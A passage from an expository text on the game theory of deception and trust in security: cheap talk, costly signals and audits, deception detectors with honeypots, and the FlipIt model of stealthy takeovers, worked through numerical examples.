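x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

At b = 0.1, the division falls at 0.3 and the client spends 0.15 or 0.65. A firm that finds a severity of 0.2 wants the client to spend 0.3. It reports "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The firm would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but the only exaggeration available would make the client spend too much even for the firm.

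A third interval is possible only if the bias is below 1/12. If the bias reaches 0.25, the dividing point between the two intervals falls to zero and only babbling is possible. At a bias of 0.1, the two-word report cuts the client's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The firm's own loss also falls, from 0.093 to 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the firm could report honest figures and be believed. The firm therefore loses more from the client's justified suspicion than it could have gained by exaggerating.

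Babbling remains an equilibrium at every bias, so the client can't be sure of getting even two useful words. Crawford and Sobel argue for the equilibrium with the most intervals, which both sides prefer before the firm knows the severity. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

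If severity can take only certain separate values, a slightly biased sender can be fully honest. With possible values of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, a firm with a bias below 1/8 has no reason to lie, because the next value up is further from what it wants than the truth is. A four-point rating scale would not have the same effect if flaws could have any severity, because firms with flaws just below a dividing line would still round up.

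A fraudster who wants to be paid regardless of the truth has a far larger bias than any of these. Wolitzky describes one exception, taken from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a sender who always wants the same thing can still be believed. A seller wants to sell either of two products to a buyer who can buy at most one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, so the buyer can believe that comparison. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off. However, the seller is honest only because they don't care at all which product the buyer takes, and this condition fails for an attacker who would profit from a wrong choice.

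### Making lies expensive

Messages are more useful if the sender loses something by sending a false one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a loss to Crawford and Sobel's model. The loss might come from random audits, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

Suppose that hosting companies' security is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A company gains one unit for each unit of security that customers believe it has, and loses 5d² if it overstates its security by d. Exaggerating slightly more benefits the company as long as the extra loss, 10d per unit, is below 1. Companies therefore exaggerate by about 0.1, except near the bottom of the scale. A company with a security of 0.5 claims 0.6, and customers correctly subtract 0.1. The company still exaggerates, even though this fools nobody, because customers would take an honest claim of 0.5 to mean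 0.4.

In this example, all companies above about 0.84 claim a perfect 1 because the scale goes no higher, so customers can't tell them apart. Kartik shows that some pooling on the highest claims persists however large the penalty for lying is, as long as the scale has a top that the best senders could claim honestly. As the penalty grows, the pool shrinks and the claims approach the truth.

Gullible receivers can have a similar effect. If some clients take every figure literally, a security firm with a small bias won't exaggerate much, because a large exaggeration would make those clients spend more than even the firm wants. Gullible receivers don't restrain a sender who wants to be believed as much as possible.

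A sender can also spend money or effort to prove something, as in Michael Spence's model of education, where able workers study longer than they otherwise would because studying is harder for less able ones. Suppose a good hosting company is worth 2 to a customer and a poor one 1, and customers pay what they expect a company to be worth. Preparing for a security audit of difficulty s costs a good company s/2 and a poor one s. If customers pay 2 only to companies that pass an audit of difficulty 1, a poor company gains nothing by passing, because the higher price just covers the cost. A good company spends 0.5 and keeps 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would get without the audit.

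The audit works as a signal because it costs a low-quality company more than a good one. Registering a convincing domain name costs an attacker about as much as it costs anyone else, so it doesn't help the recipient tell attackers from honest senders. An attacker inside a supplier's mailbox has an even stronger position, because the supplier has already paid for all the signals the account sends.

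### Messages that nobody expects

The audit game has many equilibria. Customers could insist on any difficulty between 1 and 2, and good companies would comply. There are also pooling equilibria. If 80 percent of companies are good and none takes an audit, customers pay 1.8 to all of them. A good company might try to stand out by taking an easy audit, but when no company is expected to take one, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what customers should infer from it. If customers assume that only a poor company would take the audit, they will pay 1 to any company that does, so none will.

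That belief looks unreasonable, and the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, is a way to rule it out. After an unexpected message, the receiver should put no weight on types that could not do better by sending it than they do in equilibrium, even if the receiver reacted as favourably as possible. If one of the remaining types would then be sure to gain by sending the message, the equilibrium fails.

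In the pooling equilibrium, a poor company already gets 1.8. An audit of difficulty 0.3 would leave it with at most 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so it could not gain by taking one. Customers should therefore conclude that a company with such an audit is good and pay it 2. A good company would be left with 1.85, so it takes the audit, and the pooling equilibrium no longer holds. Only the separating equilibrium with an audit of difficulty 1 passes the test.

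That result is a little troubling because good companies end up with 1.5 and poor ones with 1, when all of them had 1.8 before anyone tried to stand out. Wolitzky also reports an objection known as the Stiglitz critique. The criterion relies on an imagined speech by the sender ("I would have no reason to send this unless I were good"), but if senders can make speeches, the model should include them. With three or more types, the criterion no longer selects a single equilibrium in Spence's game, though a stricter test called D1 does.

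An added difficulty in security is that the receiver can't rule out a type of sender without knowing what that type stands to gain. A clerk who gets an unusual request may conclude that no fraudster would bother making it, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the clerk's knowledge of how fraudsters could use the request.

Wolitzky presents a 2021 model by Tommaso Denti that drops the assumption that reading a message takes no effort. If looking takes the receiver even a little effort, complete pooling on a costly signal is impossible. If every sender displayed the same security badge, receivers wouldn't bother to look at it, and bad senders would stop paying to fake it. Some bad senders must therefore go without the badge for it to be worth looking at. As looking takes less effort, the share of bad senders without the badge falls towards zero.

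### Evidence that a sender can withhold

Kartik contrasts cheap talk with research that began with 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In their models, a sender can keep quiet but cannot lie, as when a company may publish or withhold a genuine test report. Being free to keep quiet may not benefit the sender at all.

Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every company wants to look as secure as possible. If all of them kept quiet, customers would assume an average score of 0.5, so every company above 0.5 would publish. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This unravelling continues until customers treat silence as a score of zero. The result is full disclosure, even though the companies' interests conflict with the customers' just as much as in the cases where cheap talk fails.

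Unravelling requires that customers know every company has a report it could publish, and that publishing is free. If publishing costs 0.1, a company with a score of t publishes only if t − 0.1 is at least t/2, the average score of the silent companies, so the bottom fifth stay silent. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when disclosure is costly, a receiver can be worse off with more senders or with better outside information. This could be because each sender gains less from paying to disclose when the receiver is likely to learn the truth anyway.

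The clerk will have difficulty finding evidence that only an honest sender could have. Genuine old invoices and contract numbers are not enough, because an attacker who controls the supplier's mailbox has them too.

### Committing to a rule, and distrusting it

The security firm that exaggerated would have gained by giving up its freedom to choose what to report. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011, the sender publicly commits to a reporting rule before learning the truth. The rule may be partly misleading, but the receiver knows what it is.

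An example from Wolitzky's lecture can be applied to a security vendor. A customer needs either the basic or the premium package, with equal probability, and only the vendor knows which. The vendor earns 1 from the basic package and 2 from the premium one. The customer buys a package only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be the right one. The vendor commits to recommending premium to every customer who needs it and to one third of those who don't. Its premium recommendations are then right exactly 75 percent of the time, so customers follow them, and the vendor earns 5/3 per customer on average.

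Without the commitment, the vendor would recommend premium to everyone, and customers would stop listening. The vendor can earn at most 1 in equilibrium. When it does, customers who hear "premium" buy it only half of the time, so the vendor has no reason to prefer either recommendation. Only the vendor benefits from the commitment, since customers do equally well with or without it.

Software that issues alerts by a fixed, published rule could provide such a commitment, but only while the receiver can be sure that the software is running that rule. An attacker who takes over the software can secretly change the rule.

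Receivers may also discount what they hear out of general distrust, and this can backfire. *Framing Effects on Strategic Information Design under Receiver Distrust and Unknown State* (Brown and Nadendla, 2020) models a receiver that takes a weighted average of the sender's message and its own prior instead of using Bayes' rule. The weight on the message, α, measures trust. Suppose a robot is guiding a miner out of a mine. The robot believes route A is worth 10 and route B is worth 6, while the miner believes they are worth 2 and 8. If α is one half and the robot is truthful, the miner values A at 6 and B at 7 and takes the wrong route. If the robot instead claims that A is worth 13, the miner values A at 7.5 and takes the right route.

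Brown and Nadendla find that the sender has no incentive to deceive a receiver who trusts it fully (α = 1) or not at all (α = 0). Under full trust, the sender can get what it wants by telling the truth, and without trust, no message influences the receiver. Manipulation can help the sender only when trust is partial. It would be dangerous to take this as a reason to trust everyone, because the sender in their model gains when the receiver chooses well and merely has better information. A hostile sender can gain by lying to a receiver who trusts it fully.

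Caution can also make no difference. Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, study a deceiver who announces false payoffs, for instance a defender who makes a worthless server look valuable to an intruder. Both sides know how far the announced payoffs can differ from the true ones. Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that a victim who believes the announcement behaves identically to one who prepares for the worst deception within that limit.

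Suppose two servers have announced values of 10 and 7, and either could be overstated by up to 2. A cautious intruder counts them as 8 and 5 and still attacks the first. Suspicion lowers both values by the same amount, so it doesn't change the choice. This depends on the sender being able to overstate every option equally. If the intruder had checked the second server and knew it was worth 7, the pessimistic values would be 8 and 7, and the intruder would still attack the first. But if the first could be overstated by up to 4, the values would be 6 and 7, and the intruder would attack the second. A suspicious receiver therefore needs at least one option whose value the sender can't fake.

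### A provider whose security the client cannot see

A client about to send data to a cloud provider can't tell whether an attacker controls the provider's servers. One extension of the signalling game covers this case by taking the client's prior belief that the servers are compromised from a second game, between the provider and the attacker. The numbers below are invented, and the provider is assumed to know whether its servers are compromised.

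In the first stage, the provider chooses whether to defend a server. Defending lowers its payoff by 1, and a takeover of an undefended server lowers it by 4. The attacker gains 2 by attacking an undefended server and loses 1 by attacking a defended one. In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability 1/4, which makes the provider indifferent between defending and not defending. The provider leaves the server undefended with probability 1/3, which gives attacking an expected payoff of zero. The compromise probability p is the product of these two probabilities, 1/12, or about 8.3 percent.

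In the second stage, the provider tells the client whether it is secure, and the client decides whether to trust it. The client gains 1 by using a secure provider and loses 19 by using a compromised one, so it needs to be 95 percent sure that the provider is secure. The provider gains 2 from the client's business in either case. If lying carries no penalty, secure and compromised providers both claim to be secure. The client's belief that the provider is secure then stays at its prior of 91.7 percent, and the client refuses to use it.

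The provider can now buy an independent audit. The audit costs a sound provider 0.5 and a compromised one more, because a compromised provider must hide the intrusion.

| Cost of passing the audit when compromised | Compromised providers that pass | Client's response to an audited provider | Compromise probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit available | – | – | 8.3% |
| 1 | 66% | Trusts half of the time | 7.4% |
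| 3 | None | Always trusts | 6.1% |

If passing costs a compromised provider 3, that is more than the client's business is worth, so the types separate. If it costs 1, the equilibrium is partly separating. Compromised providers pass just often enough that a provider that passes is 95 percent likely to be sound, and the client trusts those that pass just often enough that compromised providers break even by passing.

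The audit also reduces the number of takeovers, although it doesn't keep attackers out. A provider that can prove it is sound loses more in a takeover, so defending becomes worthwhile at a lower attack rate. For example, when the audit costs a compromised provider 3, a sound provider loses 5.5 instead of 4 in a takeover, and the attack rate falls from 25 to about 18 percent.

Other changes in the first stage can make the client trust every provider without an audit. If the cost of defending falls from 1 to 0.5, the compromise probability halves to 4.2 percent, which is low enough for the client to do so. The same happens if the attacker's gain rises from 2 to 5, because the provider then defends five times in six and the attacker attacks no more often than before. As with Trudy's fine, changing one player's payoffs changes what the other player does.

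The client's interpretation of unexpected messages also matters here. Suppose no provider takes an audit, and the client would assume that any provider that took one was compromised. If passing costs a compromised provider 3, the intuitive criterion rules out this assumption, because such a provider could never gain by passing. If passing costs 1, a compromised provider could gain, so the criterion allows the client's suspicion, and a useful audit may go unused. The stricter D1 test rules out the suspicion even then, because a sound provider would gain from any level of trust that would tempt a compromised one.

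The weakest assumption is that the provider knows whether it has been compromised. After a stealthy takeover, a provider may sincerely say that it is secure, and the client then learns nothing beyond what it already believed.

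## How does an imperfect detector of deception change the decision to trust?

Receivers often have some evidence besides the message's claim. Email programs flag suspicious mail, and fake product reviews tend to lack concrete detail about places. Unlike Bob's phone call, a detector that uses such evidence checks every message with no extra effort from the receiver. But it misses some lies and raises false alarms about some true messages.

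Suppose the clerk's email filter flags 90 percent of false requests to change bank details and 30 percent of genuine ones. Before any request, the odds that a sender is honest are 960 to 40, or 24 to 1. If suppliers ask for a change in 10 percent of their emails and attackers in 20 percent of theirs, a request halves the odds to 12 to 1. The filter flags genuine requests a third as often as false ones, so a flag cuts the odds to 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance that the sender is honest. If the filter doesn't flag the request, the odds rise to 84 to 1.

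The clerk's threshold is 80 percent, so these rates are an equilibrium if the clerk also keeps the attacker indifferent. The clerk does this by acting on every unflagged request and one in nine flagged ones, so a false request still succeeds one time in five. Without the filter, the company received 24 false requests per 1,000 emails and gained nothing on average. With the filter, it receives 8 and gains 64 units.

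The clerk should ignore the flag if attackers are rare enough. If they controlled only 5 emails in 1,000 and always asked for a change, 87 percent of flagged requests would still be genuine, and the clerk should act on all of them.

The clerk's suppliers are honest whatever the clerk does. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu study a harder case, in which every type of sender wants the receiver to guess wrong. The sender knows its type, 0 or 1, and reports 0 or 1. A detector raises an alarm with probability β if the report is false and α if it is true, where β is at least α. The receiver sees the report and whether there was an alarm, then guesses the sender's type.

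If α and β are equal, the alarm carries no information, so the game is ordinary cheap talk. If β is 1 and α is 0, the receiver always learns the truth, so lying is useless.

### A network with decoys

In the paper's main example, the defender deceives and an intruder decides what to trust, which reverses the usual roles. The defender runs real computers and honeypots, which are decoys with no legitimate users. Real computers normally look active and decoys idle, but the defender can fake activity on a decoy, for instance by simulating mouse movements, or make a real computer look idle. The intruder may notice signs of faking, such as traffic that all comes from one automated source.

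The intruder gains 15 by attacking a real computer, loses 22 by attacking a decoy and gets nothing by leaving a machine alone. Let s be the share of decoys. Without a detector, the defender's reports are worthless, and the intruder should attack everything as long as

15(1 − s) > 22s,

which means that s is below about 0.41.

Now give the intruder a detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. Suppose first that the defender makes every machine look active. The decoys are then the false reports, so the alarm goes off for 90 percent of decoys and 30 percent of real computers. The intruder should attack a machine despite an alarm if

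0.3 × 15(1 − s) > 0.9 × 22s,

or s < 0.19. If there is no alarm, the corresponding rates are 0.7 and 0.1, and the limit rises to 0.83. If the defender instead makes every machine look idle, the real computers are the false reports, and the rates swap places.

| All machines look | Alarm | The intruder should attack if the share of decoys is below |
|---|---|---|
| Active | No | 0.83 |
| Active | Yes | 0.19 |
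| Idle | Yes | 0.67 |
| Idle | No | 0.09 |

If fewer than 9 percent of machines are decoys, the intruder attacks everything, whichever way the defender disguises the network. Between 9 and 19 percent, the defender makes everything look active, and the intruder still attacks everything. Between 67 and 83 percent, the defender makes everything look idle, and the intruder leaves everything alone. Above 83 percent, the intruder leaves everything alone under either disguise.

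The intruder therefore ignores the alarm whenever decoys make up less than 19 percent or more than 67 percent of the network. An alarm still triples the odds that an active-looking machine is a decoy, but in these cases that is not enough to change the decision.

### The equilibrium in the middle range

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu prove that no uniform disguise is stable in the middle range, whatever the intruder would infer from an unexpected report, unless β and α add up to exactly 1. Suppose that 28 percent of machines are decoys and the defender makes every machine look active. The intruder attacks only the machines without an alarm, which include 10 percent of the decoys. The defender would do better to leave the decoys idle. That report is honest, but it sets off a false alarm 30 percent of the time, and an intruder who disbelieves any report with an alarm would then attack, tripling the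 attacks on decoys.

Both sides therefore choose randomly. Let r be the share of real computers that the defender makes look idle, and d the share of decoys that it leaves idle. The defender has to make the intruder indifferent about attacking after an alarm. For active machines, this requires

0.72(1 − r) × 0.3 × 15 = 0.28(1 − d) × 0.9 × 22,

and for idle ones

0.72r × 0.9 × 15 = 0.28d × 0.3 × 22.

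The solution is r ≈ 0.09 and d ≈ 0.47. The defender disguises about one real computer in eleven and slightly more than half of the decoys.

The paper plots these values, but the formulas in its theorems give 0.06 and 0.77 for this example. The theorems cover two kinds of detector and appear to have swapped error rates, with one using the probability of an alarm where the probability of no alarm belongs and the other doing the reverse. The indifference conditions in the paper's appendix are correct. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reprints the same formulas, so the indifference conditions are a better starting point for anyone who wants to use the model.

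The intruder's beliefs show what the mixture achieves. The intruder starts with a 28 percent probability that a machine is a decoy.

| The machine looks | Probability of a decoy after seeing this | After an alarm as well | If there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 19% | 41% | 3% |
| Idle | 67% | 41% | 93% |

After an alarm, the probability is 41 percent in both cases, which makes attacking the machine and leaving it alone equally good for the intruder. The defender lies just often enough to make the alarm useless to the intruder. It can't make the absence of an alarm useless too, so when there is no alarm, the intruder attacks active machines and leaves idle ones alone.

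The intruder's behaviour after an alarm has to make both of the defender's reports equally good. Let x be the probability of leaving an active machine alone after an alarm, and z the same for an idle machine. For a real computer, which the defender wants the intruder to leave alone, the condition is

0.3x = 0.1 + 0.9z.

For a decoy it is

0.9x = 0.7 + 0.3z.

These give x = 5/6 and z = 1/6. After an alarm, the intruder believes the report one time in six and otherwise does the opposite of what it suggests.

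As a result, the intruder attacks 75 percent of real computers and 25 percent of decoys, and gains 6.56 per machine on average. Without the detector, the intruder would do best to attack every machine, for a gain of 4.64.

The intruder's strategy also works if the defender isn't playing the equilibrium. The intruder is right about each kind of machine three quarters of the time, whatever the defender reports. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu prove the general version of this result. Since x and z depend only on α and β, within the middle range the intruder doesn't have to know the exact share of decoys or what the defender wants. Bob had the same sort of guarantee with his telephone.

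### Which detectors are best for the receiver?

An imperfect detector never leads to full honesty. As with cheap talk, if an intruder expected only true reports, the defender could lie and be believed, because the intruder would attribute any alarm to detector error. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu state this result as a lemma but omit the proof.

Other results depend on how the detector trades missed deceptions against false alarms. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) describes a real test with this trade-off. Decoys often run on virtual machines, where certain processor instructions take longer than on ordinary hardware. An intruder can time a batch of these instructions and treat any machine slower than some threshold as a decoy. A lower threshold catches more decoys but raises more false alarms.

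Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu call a detector aggressive if β + α is above 1, meaning it raises false alarms more often than it misses lies. If the sum is below 1, the detector is conservative. They measure quality by β − α, which is 0.6 for all three detectors below. The figures are for the middle range, and those for truthfulness assume that the receiver's two mistakes are equally bad.

| Lies flagged | True reports flagged | Share of reports that are true | How often the receiver is right |
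|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | Not fixed | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

The sender mostly tells the truth against the aggressive detector in the first row and mostly lies against the conservative one in the last row. The paper proves that this pattern holds for all aggressive and conservative detectors when the stakes are equal. With an aggressive detector, the sender lies just often enough that a report that sets off the alarm is equally likely to be true or false. Lies set off the alarm three times as often as true reports here, so the sender tells one lie for every three true reports. With a conservative detector, the sender instead lies just often enough that a report that doesn't set off the alarm is equally likely to be true or false. Because most lies set off the alarm, this takes three lies for every true report.

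The pattern can fail if the stakes are unequal. Suppose 70 percent of machines are decoys, but the intruder gains nine times as much from attacking a real computer as it loses from attacking a decoy. The first detector is then too weak to change the intruder's decision to attack every machine. In equilibrium, the defender makes every machine look active, so 70 percent of the reports are false even though the detector is aggressive.

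More truthful reports don't necessarily help the receiver either. The receiver is right 75 percent of the time in both the first and last rows, because an alarm from a conservative detector is strong evidence of a lie and the receiver can do the opposite of what the report suggests. Truthfulness matters mainly if other people will read the reports without seeing the alarm.

Under other assumptions, better detection can lead to more lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), a sender who commits to a reporting rule in advance, like the vendor with two packages, lies more as the probability of detection rises. While detection is weak, the extra lies fully offset it, and neither side's payoff changes. In *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, where the sender's type is high or low, improving a detector's accuracy increases lying if the detector catches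 few lies to begin with. People may not respond this way. In an experiment by Samad of Utah State University, senders lied no more often when a fact-checking device flagged some of their false messages, although theory predicted that they would.

The receiver does best with the detector in the middle row, whose two error rates are equal. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu base this finding on numerical experiments and leave the proof to future work, along with the claim that better quality never hurts the receiver. Both follow fairly quickly from the equilibrium. In the middle range, the receiver is right with probability

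½ [1 + (β − α)/(1 + |β + α − 1|)].

This rises with quality, and for a given quality it is highest when the error rates are equal (β + α = 1). The receiver does better using the alarm than ignoring it throughout the middle range. Outside that range it ignores the alarm, so the alarm's error rates make no difference.

This differs from ordinary statistical practice, in which the best threshold depends on how common lies are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A phishing filter, for example, would flag more messages if fraud were common or caused large losses. Against a sender who adapts, the receiver gains nothing by adjusting the threshold in this way, because the sender changes how often it lies in response. The clerk's case is different because honest suppliers don't adapt to the filter.

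### How a deceiver can gain from a better detector

Surprisingly, the defender sometimes does better when the intruder has a better detector. Readers can check this by hand using the payoffs that Pawlick and Zhu give. The defender gains 5 when the intruder attacks a decoy, because it can study the attack, and nothing when the intruder leaves a decoy alone. It loses 10 when the intruder attacks a real computer and gains 1 when the intruder leaves one alone.

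Suppose that only 10 percent of machines are decoys.

| Intruder's detector (lies flagged / true reports flagged) | Real computers attacked | Decoys attacked | Intruder's average payoff | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 11.30 | −8.50 |
| 90% / 30% | 100% | 100% | 11.30 | −8.50 |
| 90% / 10% | 90% | 10% | 11.93 | −7.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 99% | 1% | 13.34 | −8.90 |
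| 100% / 0% | 100% | 0% | 13.50 | −9.00 |

With so few decoys, an intruder with a poor detector ignores the detector and attacks everything. The detector in the third row is just good enough to use. In a network of 1,000 machines, it leads the intruder to leave 90 decoys and 90 real computers alone. The intruder benefits because it loses more by attacking a decoy than it gains by attacking a real computer. The defender also benefits because it cares far more about protecting the 90 real computers than about losing 90 chances to study an attack.

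Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu support their finding with a numerical example, which is enough because they claim only that a better detector doesn't always hurt the deceiver. They suggest that defenders shouldn't always try to eliminate signs of deception, since these can deter attackers. That advice needs some caution, because in the table the defender's gain appears when the detector first becomes worth using and shrinks as the detector improves further. The defender is worse off with a nearly perfect detector than with none.

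A defender can also avoid attacks by adding decoys, but needs many more of them if the intruder has a detector. Without a detector, raising the share of decoys from 40 to 41 percent stops the attacks, and the defender's average payoff jumps from −4 to about 0.6. That takes 69 decoys for every 100 real computers. Against a detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the share has to exceed 67 percent, which takes 205 decoys for every 100 real computers.

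### When the error rates are wrong

The intruder's guarantee depends on knowing α and β, which the model assumes both players know. A receiver who overestimates a detector can do worse than one who has none. Suppose the intruder plays the strategy for β = 0.9, but the defender has improved its disguises and the detector now catches only 60 percent of lies. If the defender knows this, it should lie about every machine. The intruder will then be right only half of the time and, with 28 percent decoys, will gain 2.32 per machine. It would gain 4.64 by ignoring the detector and attacking every machine.

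Zhang and colleagues relax the assumption by letting only the receiver know the detection rates. They also replace the two types with a continuous scale, on which a sender can exaggerate by any amount at some cost. As in Kartik's model, senders near the top of the scale all make the same claim. The receiver then investigates to learn where in that group a sender falls. This is a more realistic use of a detector in settings where most reports are slightly false, because an alarm that means only "this is false" isn't very informative there.

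The defender also may not be free to disguise real computers, since people need to use them. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* fixes the behaviour of normal computers. It has no detector, but the intruder can still learn something from a machine's activity because only the decoys can adapt. In the paper's example, half of the real computers look active. As the share of decoys rises from just below 28 percent to just above it, the intruder goes from attacking every idle machine and 90 percent of active ones to attacking no idle machines and 80 percent of active ones. That threshold is the best share for the defender, because further decoys cost money without deterring more attacks.

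The same paper tests whether players would reach such an equilibrium by simulating an attacker and a defender who each respond to how often the other has chosen each action so far. Their behaviour settles close to the equilibrium after about 10,000 of 100,000 rounds, and the paper proves that it converges if the share of decoys is slightly off the threshold. However, 10,000 rounds is a lot of attacks to learn from, and the simulated attacker knows the share of decoys from the start.

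### Senders who study the detector

The most serious limitation is that β stays the same whatever the sender does. A fraudster who can test emails against the clerk's filter will keep rewriting them until one gets through. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) models an attacker who does this. The detector maximises the share of hostile users it catches while keeping false alarms below a limit. The attacker sits between the users and the detector and alters messages, incurring a penalty that grows as the messages depart further from their natural pattern. A parameter λ sets the size of this penalty.

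If the detector doesn't expect any tampering, the attacker's best strategy has a simple form. It makes every message that would set off the alarm less likely by a factor of e^(−1/λ), and sends harmless-looking messages more often to make up for it. A detector that would otherwise catch a share D of hostile users then catches

De^(−1/λ) / [De^(−1/λ) + 1 − D].

For a detector that catches 90 percent of hostile users when nobody evades it, this gives:

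| Cost of altering messages (λ) | Share of hostile users caught |
|---|---|
| Too high to alter anything | 90% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0 | 0% |

In this version, the attacker has no reason to change honest users' messages, so the false alarm rate stays the same. If that rate is 30 percent and λ is 0.2, honest users set off the alarm five times as often as hostile ones. If the receiver still trusts the alarm, most of the users it turns away will be honest.

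Hu and colleagues also consider a detector that expects tampering and works out which messages an evasive attacker would send. This detector does better than the naive one but worse than a detector that faces no attacker. The attacker responds by altering honest users' messages too, so that the two groups look more alike. To do this, the attacker must control everyone's messages, which most fraudsters can't do.

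If the attacker can easily alter messages, anticipating this doesn't help much. The attacker can make malicious users look identical to honest ones, and the best policy is then to flag no one, unless honest users are so rare that flagging everyone is better. This is another babbling equilibrium. A detector is useful against an adaptive sender only if it looks for something hard to fake, as with the cloud provider's audit.

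Hu and colleagues illustrate the model with 25,193 connection records from 1998, taken from a simulated US Air Force network. Logins failed in about 97 percent of the hostile connections and 29 percent of the normal ones. The detector that accounts for tampering outperforms the naive one on these figures. However, the comparison uses the model's attacker, so it doesn't show how well either detector would do against a human attacker.

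Repeated messages from the same user help the receiver. In simulations with up to 15 messages, both detectors approach perfect accuracy, though more slowly than without an attacker. The naive detector takes longer to catch hostile users, and the detector that expects tampering takes longer to stop raising false alarms. The simulations assume that altering messages carries a penalty and that no attacker takes over an honest user's account partway through.

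## How often does an attacker control a system when takeovers go unseen?

So far, the compromise probability p has mostly been fixed in advance. The cloud provider's came from a single-round contest, but real attackers come back. They break into a machine, lose it when the owner reinstalls the software, and break in again. For much of that time, neither side may know who has control. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of contest under the name "stealthy takeover."

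Three of its four authors worked at RSA Laboratories, part of a security company that attackers had breached in 2011. According to van Dijk and colleagues, the attackers were reportedly after secrets held by organisations that relied on RSA's authentication tokens. Most cryptography is designed on the assumption that keys stay secret. But an attacker who copies a key can read or sign messages as its owner, and because the owner still has the key, nothing looks wrong. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore assume that attackers will steal everything, repeatedly, and use their model to study how often the owner should take the system back.

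### The contest and its equilibrium

Each player has a button and a light. A player pays a fee to press the button, which gives that player control. The light flashes only if the press transferred control from the other player, so a player has to pay for a move to find out who held the system. A move might be a password change or a clean reinstallation for the defender, or a phishing campaign for the attacker. A player's net gain is its share of time in control minus what it spends on moves.

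Suppose a month of control is worth 1 to either side. The defender resets the system d times a month at a cost of c each, and the attacker breaks in a times a month at a cost of k each. Both move at regular intervals, but each starts at a random time, so neither can predict the other's moves.

If the defender is at least as fast as the attacker, the chance of a break-in between one reset and the next is a/d. The break-in is equally likely to come at any point in that interval, so the attacker holds the system for half of the interval on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

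a/(2d).

If the attacker is faster, the same reasoning gives the defender a share of d/(2a). With the defender faster, the net gains are

defender: 1 − a/(2d) − cd

attacker: a/(2d) − ka.

The attacker's net gain can be rewritten as a(1/(2d) − k). If the defender resets more often than 1/(2k) times a month, every break-in loses money and the attacker should stop. If the defender resets less often, every break-in pays and the attacker should speed up. The two sides can be in equilibrium only at d = 1/(2k). The defender, for its part, should add resets until another one costs as much as it saves, which happens when a/(2d²) = c. Together these give

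d = 1/(2k) and a = c/(2k²),

as long as c is no larger than k.

Suppose a reset costs 0.1 and a break-in costs 0.4. The defender then resets 1.25 times a month, or every 24 days, and the attacker breaks in 0.3125 times a month, or every 96 days. Each break-in lasts 12 days on average, so the attacker controls the system 12.5 percent of the time. That control is worth 0.125 a month, which equals the cost of the break-ins, so the attacker's net gain is zero. The defender's net gain is 0.75 a month.

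| Cost of a reset | Cost of a break-in | Resets per month | Break-ins per month | Attacker's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.16 | 6.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 6.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 87.5% |

As in the inspection games, changing one side's costs can change what the other side does. Halving the cost of a reset halves the number of break-ins, though the defender resets no more often. As long as a reset costs less than a break-in, the attacker's share is c/(2k), which depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

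### What this means for someone reading a message

Laszka, Horvath and colleagues note in *FlipThem* that the share of time a player is in control equals the probability that the player is in control at a random moment, which is the p that a receiver needs. Bob trusts the pump reports whenever p is below 20 percent, so at 12.5 percent he should trust them even if the attacker always lies. The clerk should not trust every request at 12.5 percent, because that would be safe only if p were below about 2.4 percent.

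A receiver who knows when the last reset took place can do better than one who relies on the average value of p. In the example, p is zero just after a reset and rises by about one percentage point a day, reaching 25 percent just before the next reset. Bob should trust reports for the first 19 days of each 24-day cycle and ignore them for the last five. This reduces his average loss only slightly, from 0.625 to 0.60, but it would matter more if resets were less frequent.

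The attacker's share of messages can differ from its share of time in control. If an attacker controls the system 12.5 percent of the time but sends messages twice as often as the honest owner would, 22 percent of messages come from the attacker.

Control may also be worth more to one side than to the other. *Flip the Cloud* (2015) accounts for this by dividing each player's move cost by the value that player places on control. If control becomes worth twice as much to the attacker, the effective cost of a break-in falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and p doubles to 25 percent. An attacker presumably gains more from controlling a source that people believe than one they ignore, so receivers can raise p by trusting the source.

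The defender also chooses how often to reset the system based on its own costs and losses. It stops adding resets when another would cost it more than it saves, and it doesn't count losses to people who act on false messages unless it has to pay for them.

### Regular or random timing?

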